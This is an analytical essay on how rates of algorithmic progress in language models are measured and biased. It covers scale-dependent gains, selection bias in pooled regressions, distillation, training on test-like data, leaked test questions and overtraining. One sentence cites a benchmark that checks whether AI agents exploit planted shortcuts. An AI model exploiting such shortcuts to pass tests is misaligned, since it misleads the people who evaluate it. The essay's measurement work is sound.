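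The appendix estimates from ten capability bands don't use *k*. They range from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The estimates at each extreme come from two bands that overlap by two thirds, so they are less informative than they look. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300×, and the band from 1.2 to 1.5 gave 400×. The two highest bands, which together cover scores from 2.0 to 2.4, both gave 2×. The ten bands therefore provide far fewer than ten independent estimates.

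The bands are also wide. At the average slope, reaching the top of a band 0.3 units wide takes about six times as much compute as reaching the bottom, yet the calculation treats models at both ends as equally capable. That sixfold difference is as large as the progress Ho and colleagues estimate for a year.

Ho and colleagues also tracked the best model at each of 19 levels of training compute, where capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year. Using the average slope for *k*, this converts to a computeEquivalent rate of exp(0.4 / 0.168), or about 11× a year. Both medians are close to the 9× rate for models with the highest *b*, which makes sense because all three calculations select the most efficient models available. They trust their two-step estimate slightly more, which seems justified for the central figure, though its range of 1× to 50× is wide.

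### When better algorithms change the slope

The estimates so far assume that better algorithms raise *b* and leave *k* alone. Suppose instead that an old recipe has slope *k*₁ and quality *b*₁, and a new one has *k*₂ and *b*₂. For a new model trained with compute *F*, the compute-equivalent gain is

gain = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁ + (*k*₂ − *k*₁) log *F*) / *k*₁)

With equal slopes, the term containing *F* disappears and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new slope is 10% higher, the gain grows in proportion to *F*^0.1. GPT-4.5 used about 49 times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B, so its gain from the same new recipe would be about 1.5 times as large (49^0.1). A gain of 4× at Qwen's scale would be 5.9× at GPT-4.5's. Lifland guessed at an effect of about this size when he raised his estimate from 4× to 6.3× a year in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025).

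The rate of algorithmic progress measured with a family of modest-sized models can therefore be accurate at that scale but wrong for the largest training runs. Checking how close the family is to the efficiency frontier doesn't reveal this error, because the models it is compared with used similar amounts of compute.

Measuring such effects requires training old and new designs at several scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and small LSTMs, the older design, with 1.6 million to 11.2 million. They tuned the learning rate for each design and measured how well the models predicted web text. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest model would have used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

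The lines for the two designs were not parallel, because the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. But when Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four changes that developers had made since 2017, its line was almost parallel to the modern Transformer's. The gains from the four changes, tested individually, multiplied to 3.43×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the retro version. They suggest that removing one modern component damages a design whose other parts were chosen to work with it.

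Gundlach and colleagues found one more improvement that depends on scale, by calculation rather than experiment. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most additional compute for larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Following the older advice takes increasingly more compute at larger scales, and nearly 10× as much at the scale they project for 2025.

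For 2017 to 2025, they project a gain of 21,400× relative to an LSTM, provided that compute grows as it did historically. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 846, and the better balance of model size and data contributes a factor of nearly 10. Together, these two changes account for 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the gain over the same period at only 155× when compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over eight years, that is about 1.9× a year, compared with about 3.5× a year for the 21,400× gain. The original paper gives a lower figure of 20× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but that can't be right if the Transformer alone was already 26 times as efficient at a thirtieth of that compute.

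The choice of older design as a baseline affects measured progress as much as the amount of compute does. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers that use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network is active for each token. Each model uses more compute than the last but is otherwise built the same way. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× against an ordinary Transformer, which means no progress. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore mistake the effect of rising compute for steady algorithmic progress.

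These projections warrant a lot of caution. The estimate for 2025 assumes a frontier of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than GPT-3 used but about a million times the compute of the largest experiment. If the Transformer's advantage grows as a power of compute, an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of two over that range. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might reduce the gap. Their total for 2012 to 2023 was 6,930×, against 22,000× in an earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues think that data selection, better tokenizers or many small innovations they left out could account for the remaining factor of about 3.

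The results weaken estimates from recent families less than the large totals suggest. Every Qwen and LLaMA generation uses the Transformer and came out after the Chinchilla results, so comparing generations doesn't count either of the two large changes as new progress. The nearly parallel lines for the modern and retro Transformers also support the assumption of a constant *k* for routine refinements.

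More recent changes could still break that assumption. Gundlach and colleagues treat the benefit from a mixture of experts as a constant 2×. Forethought cites higher estimates from two other studies, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but both studies found that the benefit grows with compute. Qwen2.5-72B uses its whole network for every token, while Qwen3-235B uses less than a tenth of its own, so part of the gain between them may depend on their scale.

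Training models to reason may also work better at large scales. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. Other improvements may help less as scale increases. Forethought points to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing low-quality training text helps small training runs and eventually hurts large ones.

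Data on released models don't settle which effect is larger. In the appendix estimates by Ho and colleagues, the yearly rise in capability was 1.6 units at about 10²³ FLOP, mostly 0.3 or 0.4 around 10²⁴, and 1.2 above 10²⁶, where each trend is based on three models. If we took Meta's slopes literally, the fall from 0.20 to 0.12 would mean the advantage of LLaMA 3.1's recipe over LLaMA 2's shrinks by a factor of 2.5 with every tenfold increase in compute. A better test would need two generations from the same developer, each with several undistilled models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

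## The case for using all models and correcting for differences between developers

Estimates based on model families draw on very few developers. All three slopes behind the central 6× estimate came from Meta's models, and Lifland's 4× came mainly from Alibaba's. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues avoided choosing a family by fitting a single equation to about 230 language models from around 200 papers, and arrived at the familiar rate of about 3× a year. But the equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given date. If developers with better algorithms or data tend to use more or less compute than others, the estimated rate is wrong, and adding more models doesn't correct it.

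### How the pooled equation works

The equation extends the Chinchilla formula for the prediction error of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

error = floor + *A* / (*p* × *N*)^α + *B* / (*q* × *D*)^β

The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The new terms, *p* and *q*, stand for how efficiently models use parameters and data. Each grows by a fixed percentage a year. If *q* has doubled since some earlier date, a new model learns as much from one token as a model from that date learned from two. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply. If *p* and *q* each doubled every 16 months, the compute needed for a given error would halve every 8 months.

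The errors come from tests on three standard collections of text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used at most three models from any one paper, so that no single team's results would dominate. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the others.

Pooling also avoids having to choose a performance target, because a pooled equation uses models at every level of performance. The choice of target greatly affected Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates for image classifiers.

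Even with so many models, the estimate is imprecise. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues get a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, from the preferred equation in their preprint, and 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year, in the later conference version. Combining the different versions of the equation gives 7.5 months, or 3× a year, with an interval from 1.4× to about 130×. The researchers are sceptical of the fast end of that interval.

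As a check, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also compared models with similar errors directly, which requires no equation. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for one level of error and every 16.6 months for another, which is 2× and 1.7× a year, slower than 3×. They don't rely on these rates, because few models qualify and the result depends on the level of error chosen.

### Why pooling can give the wrong rate

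Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the idea that efficiency depends only on the date. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university laboratories all had equally good algorithms in 2025. He therefore adds an unobserved quality term, ε, to the efficiency of data:

log *q* = *g* × years + ε

Here *g* is the yearly rate of progress in log units, and ε is how far a model's methods are ahead of or behind the average for its date. To simplify the algebra, he assumes that the model has so many parameters that they no longer limit it, and that the floor is zero. Taking logs gives

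log error = constant − β log *D* − β*g* × years − βε

The pooled equation, simplified in the same way, lacks the last term. A regression estimates β from how error falls with more data, and β*g* from how it falls over time. Dividing β*g* by β gives the rate of progress.

Leaving out ε biases the estimate of β if ε is related to the amount of data, and otherwise only adds noise. The two may be related because developers choose how much data and compute to use, and can test their methods in small experiments first. If developers with better methods also use more data, their models have lower errors for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole difference to data. It then overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. These biases reverse if developers with better methods use less data.

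Whitfill proves more generally that the bias in the rate has the opposite sign to the covariance between quality and the log of data size. The theorem assumes that datasets grow over time, that more data and better algorithms both reduce error, and that the covariance is not extremely negative.

His formula for the bias can be rearranged to show how large it is:

measured *g* + *s* = (true *g* + *s*) / (1 + *r*)

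In this version, *s* is the yearly growth in the log of data size, and *r* is the covariance divided by the variation in log data size that release dates don't explain. We know how fast error fell in total, so if we overestimate how much of the fall came from data, we underestimate how much came from algorithms.

There are economic reasons to expect a bias in either direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because a strong engineering team tends to be good at both, and progress would then look too slow. But a company with better algorithms may need less data. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's algorithms are good enough to beat xAI's best model with only a modest amount of data. If Anthropic just wants to have the leading model, it has no reason to use more, so better algorithms go with less data and progress looks too fast.

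To see how much this could matter, Whitfill ran simulations that used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study but invented quality differences. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The regression's average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between quality and log data size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These percentages are log rates, so a true rate of about 1.6× a year would appear as 1.2× in the first case and 2.5× in the second. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much variation in quality he assumed.

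Both results fit the rearranged formula if *s* is about 0.95 (datasets grew by about 2.6× a year) and *r* is about 0.25 or −0.25. So fairly modest selection is enough to cause a large error.

### Is the published rate nine times too high?

Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual bias. Experiments that keep the training recipe fixed give a β of about 0.37, but the pooled estimate is about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β*g* divided by β, a β that is nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. This ninefold correction applies to the log rate, so an estimate of 3× a year would fall to 1.13×.

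He calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. The ratio is also sensitive to which estimates are used. DeepMind's original Chinchilla formula has a data exponent of 0.28, which would make the ratio 7. The conference version of the pooled study gives β as 0.030, which would raise the ratio to 12.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already offered a different explanation for their low exponents. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In much of that range, the Chinchilla formula and an older one with much lower exponents have similar slopes, so it is hard to tell from the data which formula fits better.

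The ninefold figure also conflicts with an independent calculation from the formula for the bias, using the *s* of 0.95 inferred from the simulation and a measured *g* of about 0.9. If selection alone had reduced β from 0.37 to 0.04, then 1 + *r* would be 0.04 / 0.37, or about 0.11. The true *g* would be (0.9 + 0.95) × 0.11 − 0.95, or roughly −0.75. Models would have become about half as efficient at using data every year, which nobody believes. In this simplified equation, the true rate of progress falls to zero once selection makes β too small by a factor of about 2.

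The floor is a more likely explanation for much of the difference. The experimental exponent describes how fast the error above the floor falls, whereas the preferred pooled equation sets the floor to zero, so its exponent describes how fast the whole error falls. Leaving out the floor makes both β and β*g* smaller, and their ratio changes little. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried adding a floor and found that their results hardly changed, but they also say that they could not estimate the floor well from their data, which weakens this check.

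Whitfill's theorem still holds without the ninefold estimate. Developers choose their compute with some knowledge of how good their methods are, and the data in a pooled regression can't reveal the resulting bias. The slower rates from direct comparisons are weak evidence that 3× was too high for the years before 2023.

### What following a single developer removes

In released models, ε combines a developer's lasting advantage, changes in that advantage, and whatever made a particular model turn out well or badly. Following only Qwen removes the lasting advantage, so it no longer matters if Alibaba is always better than a university laboratory and always uses more compute. It doesn't remove changes in the advantage, as the gap formula showed.

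A single family also makes it harder to separate the effect of compute from that of time, because developers tend to increase compute with each release. For example, Qwen-14B, Qwen1.5-72B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B came out over 12 months, and release date alone explains more than 99% of the variation in the log of their compute. Their compute typically differs from a steady trend by little more than a tenth, which leaves a regression on these models almost no independent variation from which to estimate the effect of compute.

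This also makes selection a bigger problem, because the formula for *r* divides by the variation that dates don't explain, which is tiny here. Even a slight tendency for Alibaba to use more compute when it had a better recipe would cause a large bias.

Comparing several model sizes within a generation, or comparing models of similar compute, as Lifland did, avoids much of this problem. But using only each generation's largest model may give a worse estimate than pooling models from every developer.

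### Correcting for developers in a pool of 809 models

We can also keep the large pool and estimate a separate efficiency level for each developer. Mertens and colleagues did this for the MMLU-Pro scores of their 809 models. They gave ten major developers their own terms in the equation and sorted the rest into three groups by typical model size.

Terms for the release period measure shared progress, the efficiency improvement that remains after adjusting for compute and developer. Estimating progress this way is close to averaging the trends of many families. Over the full sample, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart.

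Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the major developers' models alone, and then on the smaller and larger halves of those models. The table converts their coefficients into compute savings and yearly rates. The scores are in log-odds, the log of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

| Sample | Models | Rise in log-odds from ten times the compute | Total compute saving | Yearly rate |
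|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51× | 11× |

Even with developer terms included, the estimated rate depends heavily on the sample. The estimates in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from no progress, and the fourth is very imprecise. Moving its period coefficient by one standard error in either direction gives between 5× and 26× a year. The last two rows differ because the period coefficient is about three times as large for the larger models, and the effect of compute is less than half as large. As with LLaMA 3.1, a smaller effect of compute gives a higher estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

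The 3.5× figure does not describe a steady trend either. In the full sample, all the shared progress came between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024. The estimate for the third period is slightly lower than the estimate for the second.

### How much of the frontier is compute?

Mertens and colleagues attribute most performance at the capability frontier to training compute. They put its share at 77% for Llama 2-70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in their last. They summarise this as 80% to 90%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues similarly attributed 60% to 95% of performance gains to greater scale.

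Between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5, the score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. According to the regression, the extra compute alone would have raised it by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta by 0.3. The remaining −1.3 is specific to the two models, because GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model.

These figures are less certain than they look, partly because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about ten times the estimate in the Epoch AI dataset. With the lower figure, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9. Also using the slope for larger models would reduce this to about 1.3, roughly half of the total rise. When Mertens and colleagues exclude the uncertain estimates, compute is still the largest contributor, so that conclusion seems safer than the exact percentage.

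The lower compute estimate would also shrink the part specific to the two models. GPT-4.5's shortfall relative to OpenAI's usual efficiency, compared with Llama 2-70B's position relative to Meta's, corresponds to a factor of 44 in compute under the higher estimate and about 4 under the lower one. Errors in compute estimates can therefore look like changes in a developer's efficiency.

### Do developers have a steady advantage?

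If the developer advantages that Mertens and colleagues estimate were stable, they would cancel out when comparing models within a single family. But the ranking of developers depends on model size. In the full sample, Qwen is about three times as efficient as DeepSeek, while among the larger models, the coefficients imply that DeepSeek is nearly six times as efficient as Qwen.

DeepSeek's low position in the full sample may be partly due to an overestimate of its compute. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 18 times the figure Lifland used. The standard formula gives roughly this result when applied to all 671 billion of the model's parameters instead of the 37 billion that are active for each token. Overstating a model's compute by a factor of 18 makes its recipe look 18 times less efficient. Anyone comparing a family that uses the whole network for every token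 with one that doesn't has to avoid this error.

Mertens and colleagues note that the 41-fold spread among individual models also includes the effect of any change in a developer's methods over time. They can't tell how much of the spread comes from such changes and how much from experiments, specialised models or chance.

Much of the spread probably comes from fine-tuned versions, since 770 models on the leaderboard trace back to 211 base models. A family method that follows only the main releases avoids that part of the spread. But the regression doesn't support assuming that a family's gap is constant, and Qwen's appeared to change.

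Developer terms also don't correct for selection within a company. If OpenAI or Alibaba uses its best recipes for its largest training runs, the regression will still attribute some of the recipes' benefit to compute. The unexplained part of each model's score can't reveal this bias, because a regression of this kind always makes that part uncorrelated with compute.

There is a little evidence on selection between companies. Developers whose models were larger than others of the same period tended to be less efficient, as would be expected if developers with better methods used less compute. In that case, pooled estimates without developer terms would be too high. But the relationship was not statistically significant, and overcounted compute for models such as DeepSeek-V3 could explain part of it.

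### A pooled trend with slopes from two families

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses two model families to measure the effect of compute and models from many developers to measure overall growth. It estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year.

Their measure of capability is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. The calculation assumes that compute and better algorithms raise it in the same way:

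growth in time horizon = slope × (growth in compute + algorithmic progress)

All growth rates are in log units per year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the slope by comparing models of different sizes within the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 generations. Models in each generation share nearly the same training recipe, so selection between developers can't distort the slope. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

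A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 1.19 log units a year. Dividing this by the slope gives about 2.6. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 1.265 of that to algorithms, or 3.5× a year, which leaves compute growth of about 3.9× a year. With the same growth in time horizon and compute, algorithmic progress would be 5× a year if the slope were 0.40 and 2.8× if it were 0.50.

Their 95% interval is 1.9× to 37× a year. They consider the central estimate a close match for the 2024 result, but the interval is wide enough to include most published estimates. One advantage of their estimate is that it includes the effect of training after the main run, because the time horizons are measured on finished models.

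The two slopes are also uncertain. The time horizons of the Qwen models were inferred from other benchmarks, and the tests of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The lines flatten for the largest models, though adjusting for inefficient ratios of data to parameters removes some of the flattening. If the effect of compute really weakens at large scale, 3.5× is too low for the leading models. Whitfill and colleagues urge caution because they have only two families.

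### Experiments instead of released models

Whitfill's preferred remedy is to assign compute or algorithms at random instead of studying the combinations companies chose. If researchers train models with an old algorithm and a new one at the same compute budgets, an algorithm's quality can't influence how much compute it gets. Gundlach and colleagues took this approach in their small-scale tests of Transformers and LSTMs.

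He also suggests looking for events that change a developer's compute for reasons unrelated to its algorithms. Economists call such an event an instrument. A delayed chip shipment might qualify, if the quality of the developer's algorithms had no bearing on the delay. A convincing instrument would let researchers keep using released models, but it would have to affect enough developers to give a useful estimate.

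Ho, the pooled study's lead author, has come to a similar view. In November 2025, he and Whitfill argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that the debate over whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development needs experiments, because the existing data and assumptions are shaky.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible, is one public source of experimental evidence. Under the rules described in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model can use about 124 million active parameters per token, similar to the smallest GPT-2. Contributors change the architecture or training procedure, and an entry sets a record if it is faster than all earlier ones.

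The speedrun fixes the hardware and the target, so a developer can't hide a weak recipe by using more compute. But Gundlach warns that it misses improvements that depend on scale, and that contestants tune their methods to the benchmark. The speedrun also measures time instead of operations, so code that makes better use of the chips counts as progress even if the number of FLOP stays the same.

METR (2026) used the speedrun to estimate that, at the current margin, a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Halving the training time in steps of 1% would take about 69 steps and cost around $170,000, if the price of each step stayed the same. This helps estimate how much research a given improvement requires, which can't be measured from released models, but it doesn't give a yearly rate for the industry.

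Other recent work on AI and research productivity is not experimental in this sense. In July 2026, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa published a study with Epoch AI of code contributions to OpenAI's Codex project. Contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. This may indicate that AI tools make programmers more productive, but Lee and Kwa didn't assign the tools at random or compare training recipes.

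Researchers could test the family method directly by training the recipes from two generations of one family from scratch at several scales. Training each recipe once at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP would take about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP in total, less than a tenth of what Alibaba used for Qwen-14B. The main obstacle to testing Qwen this way is that outsiders don't have Alibaba's training data. OLMo is a better candidate because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and code, although OLMo is almost useless for the other methods because it lacks comparable scores.

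## What a family's trend can mistake for better algorithms

Analysts have to attribute any improvement that estimated training compute doesn't explain to algorithmic progress until someone retrains models with both generations' recipes side by side. Some of that improvement may come from training on another model's outputs or on test-like questions, or from longer answers. Other choices hide progress, such as training a small model on more text than makes efficient use of training compute.

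These influences, like the gap to the efficiency frontier, distort a family's trend only if they change between generations. If uncounted help halved the compute needed for the newer model alone, a comparison over seven months would overstate the yearly rate by a factor of 3.3, and one over three years by a factor of 1.26.

### Teachers whose compute nobody counts

The usual compute estimate for a distilled model leaves out its teacher, the stronger model it learned from. Developers can get a similar benefit by having a strong model write part of the training text.

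Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for Qwen2.5 models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The compute figures below for the Qwen models come from applying the standard formula to 18 trillion tokens.

| Model | Own training compute (FLOP) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 94.3% | 62.1% |
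| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled | 7.6 × 10²³ | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, distilled | 1.6 × 10²³ | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores within five points of its teacher on mathematics with about a fifth of the compute, but it is 22 points behind on the science questions. Distillation can therefore make a family look much more efficient in mathematics than in general. Distilling from R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the number Qwen2.5 was already trained on, so it hardly changes the student's compute estimate.

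Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation saves several times the compute, but probably less than tenfold.

Lifland left out Qwen3 because of distillation, but Qwen2.5 was also trained partly on text written by earlier models. According to Qwen Team, Alibaba used Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematical version of it to generate training text on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Alibaba also used Qwen2 models to rate the quality of other text and sort it by subject, which it considers a significant advance on the filtering it used for Qwen2. The account of the training data does not give the share that was synthetic.

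How much this matters depends on how we divide the teacher's compute among its students. Qwen2-72B took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Counting all of it toward Qwen2.5-14B would nearly triple the student's compute and wipe out the twofold gain in one of Lifland's comparisons. But the teacher was used for all seven open sizes of Qwen2.5, which together took about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spreading its compute across them adds only 21% and lowers the yearly rate from 3.3× to 2.4×. Generating the text adds little, since a trillion tokens from a 72-billion-parameter model would take about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the seven models' total.

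If the older generation also had a teacher, some of this correction cancels. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) made this point about the falling cost of running models, arguing that distillation brings a large gain once and that small models then improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that the benefit continues because a better teacher produces a better student of the same size. He seems right about small models catching up with large ones, but then much of the student's progress comes from improvements in its teacher.

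### When to exclude distilled models

Lifland and Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models, whereas Scher kept them. They wanted to measure different things.

As Scher argues, a measure of catch-up progress should include them as long as followers have access to the stronger models. He cites a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, and developers could restrict their strongest models in other ways.

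Distilled models give the wrong measure of progress at the frontier. In a survey for Epoch AI, Ho imagines that the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation would let a developer reproduce the resulting model with less compute, but it wouldn't let anyone build a more capable model with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst measuring frontier progress should leave out distilled models or add a share of the teacher's compute to theirs.

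It is often impossible to tell which models to leave out, because many developers don't disclose how they used other models in training. Ho suspects, for example, that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. A strict rule would mostly remove models from developers who disclose such use.

The same doubt applies to DeepSeek, which otherwise met Lifland's criteria better than Qwen. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs. If such training accounted for a factor of 3 in DeepSeek's progress between V2 and V4-Pro, the rate attributable to better algorithms would fall from 3.5× to about 2× a year. The factor of 3 is illustrative, since nobody outside the company knows how much any such training helped.

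### Practice for the test

Developers can also raise scores by training on material that resembles the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from leaking the test questions. A model can get better at multiple-choice exams by practising on other multiple-choice questions, which the paper considers legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

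"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It divides them at November 2023, around when developers began to describe training on data relevant to benchmark tasks. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

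Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between them was small and no longer statistically significant on either test.

In a reverse experiment, training only some of the older models on the practice material gave those models an advantage much like the one newer models had. Training both groups on the material removed the advantage.

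Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Scored this way, newer models did no better than older ones. With the answers listed as options, newer models did much better. On MMLU, switching from listed options to continuations removed their lead. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but not necessarily at the material being tested.

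In one comparison, before the extra preparation, Qwen1.5 looked clearly more efficient than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family of open research models. With equal preparation, all three followed nearly the same line. Alibaba had included instructions and answers in Qwen1.5's main training data, so some of the efficiency that makes Qwen seem a good family to follow may come from preparation for the tests.

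The later Qwen trend includes less of this bias than a comparison that starts with Llama 2, because it starts with Qwen1.5, which was already well prepared. How much bias remains depends on how much more Alibaba prepared Qwen2.5. It probably prepared Qwen2.5 much more for mathematics and code, because it added the training data from its specialised Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder models. This could partly explain why Lifland found that the compute needed fell faster in mathematics and coding than on general tests.

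With equal preparation, the improvement since November 2023 in the best performance at each level of compute also shrank to about a sixth of its original size. This figure compares areas on a graph of scores against compute, so we can't divide a yearly rate of algorithmic progress by six. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the problem also affected MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the two general tests used in Lifland's fixed-performance estimates.

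Anyone could apply the same remedy to Qwen's open models. Preparing Qwen2.5-72B for MMLU in this way would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/200,000 of its original training compute. If the trend from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5 remained afterwards, we could be much more confident in it. The remedy is harder to apply to tests of long programming tasks, because suitable practice material is scarce and developers may keep theirs secret.

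### Questions that leak

Direct leaks of test questions have the same effect on a trend and are harder to justify. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether AI agents exploit planted shortcuts, reviews how leaks happen. Developers often search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but paraphrased questions pass this check. Test questions can also enter the training data through datasets derived from the test.

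Qwen2.5's later training in mathematics used public datasets, school problems and synthetic problems. Any of these sources could have contained reworded test questions, but the use of these sources is not by itself evidence that any did.

Shah thought Scher's catch-up estimates were too high partly because of contamination, but he suspected that it was a small factor. The experiments with question formats support him, because newer models that had memorised the answers to ARC and HellaSwag should have had some advantage in the original format too. An analyst can reduce the risk of contamination by testing both generations on questions written after Alibaba collected the newer model's data.

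### Small models trained on too much text

Overtraining usually makes progress look slower than it is. A developer expecting heavy use may choose a smaller model and train it on far more text than is compute-optimal. Each answer then takes less compute, but training takes more than a larger model would have needed to perform equally well.

The Chinchilla formula for prediction error, used earlier to examine the slope of LLaMA 3.1, gives a rough estimate of the penalty. At the compute Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-14B, the formula's best balance is about 50 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, whereas Alibaba trained 14 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The last column shows how much more compute each model used than the best balance would have needed for the same error. These are independent calculations.

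| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Excess compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 3 | 1.1× |
| Qwen2-72B | 72 | 7 | 1.0× |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 18 | 1.0× |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 18 | 1.2× |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 18 | 1.6× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 18 | 2.3× |

The largest model in each generation is close to the best balance between model size and training data, so comparing only these models avoids the problem. But Lifland compared models with similar training compute, and the newer model in such a pair is usually smaller and more heavily overtrained.

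One of his seven-month comparisons probably matches Qwen1.5-72B with Qwen2.5-14B. Correcting for overtraining raises the gain from 2× to about 3.1×, and the yearly rate from 3.3× to 7×. If one of his three-month comparisons matches Qwen2-72B with Qwen2.5-32B, what he saw as little improvement was a gain of about 1.2×, or 2.3× a year. Overtraining could therefore offset much of the bias from teachers and exam practice.

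How a model's compute is split between size and training data also affects how we read the finding that progress largely disappears after equal preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3-8B closely matches Llama 2-70B, which took similar compute to train. By the formula, the newer model's small size and 15 trillion training tokens should have put it at a disadvantage of about a factor of 2. Because it still matched the older model, which came out nine months earlier, the implied progress is about 2.6× a year.

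These corrections are uncertain. DeepMind fitted its formula to models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than Qwen2.5-14B, which had almost 1,300. The formula also describes a model's error in predicting text, not its exam scores.

### Longer answers in place of training

Reasoning models improve their scores by writing long answers, which don't add to the usual estimate of training compute. Progress therefore looks faster when the newer model reasons and the older one doesn't. A commenter on Scher's analysis for MIRI gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about 50 on the Intelligence Index with reasoning and 41 without.

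Ho's survey cites a study in which early reasoning models were roughly ten times as compute-efficient on GPQA and MATH. A tenfold gain within a seven-month comparison would multiply the yearly rate by about 52.

Some of that gain is real algorithmic progress, because developers had to discover how to train models to reason usefully. Scher sees no more reason to subtract it than to subtract the benefit of a better architecture. But it also makes every answer cost users more, which most training improvements don't do.

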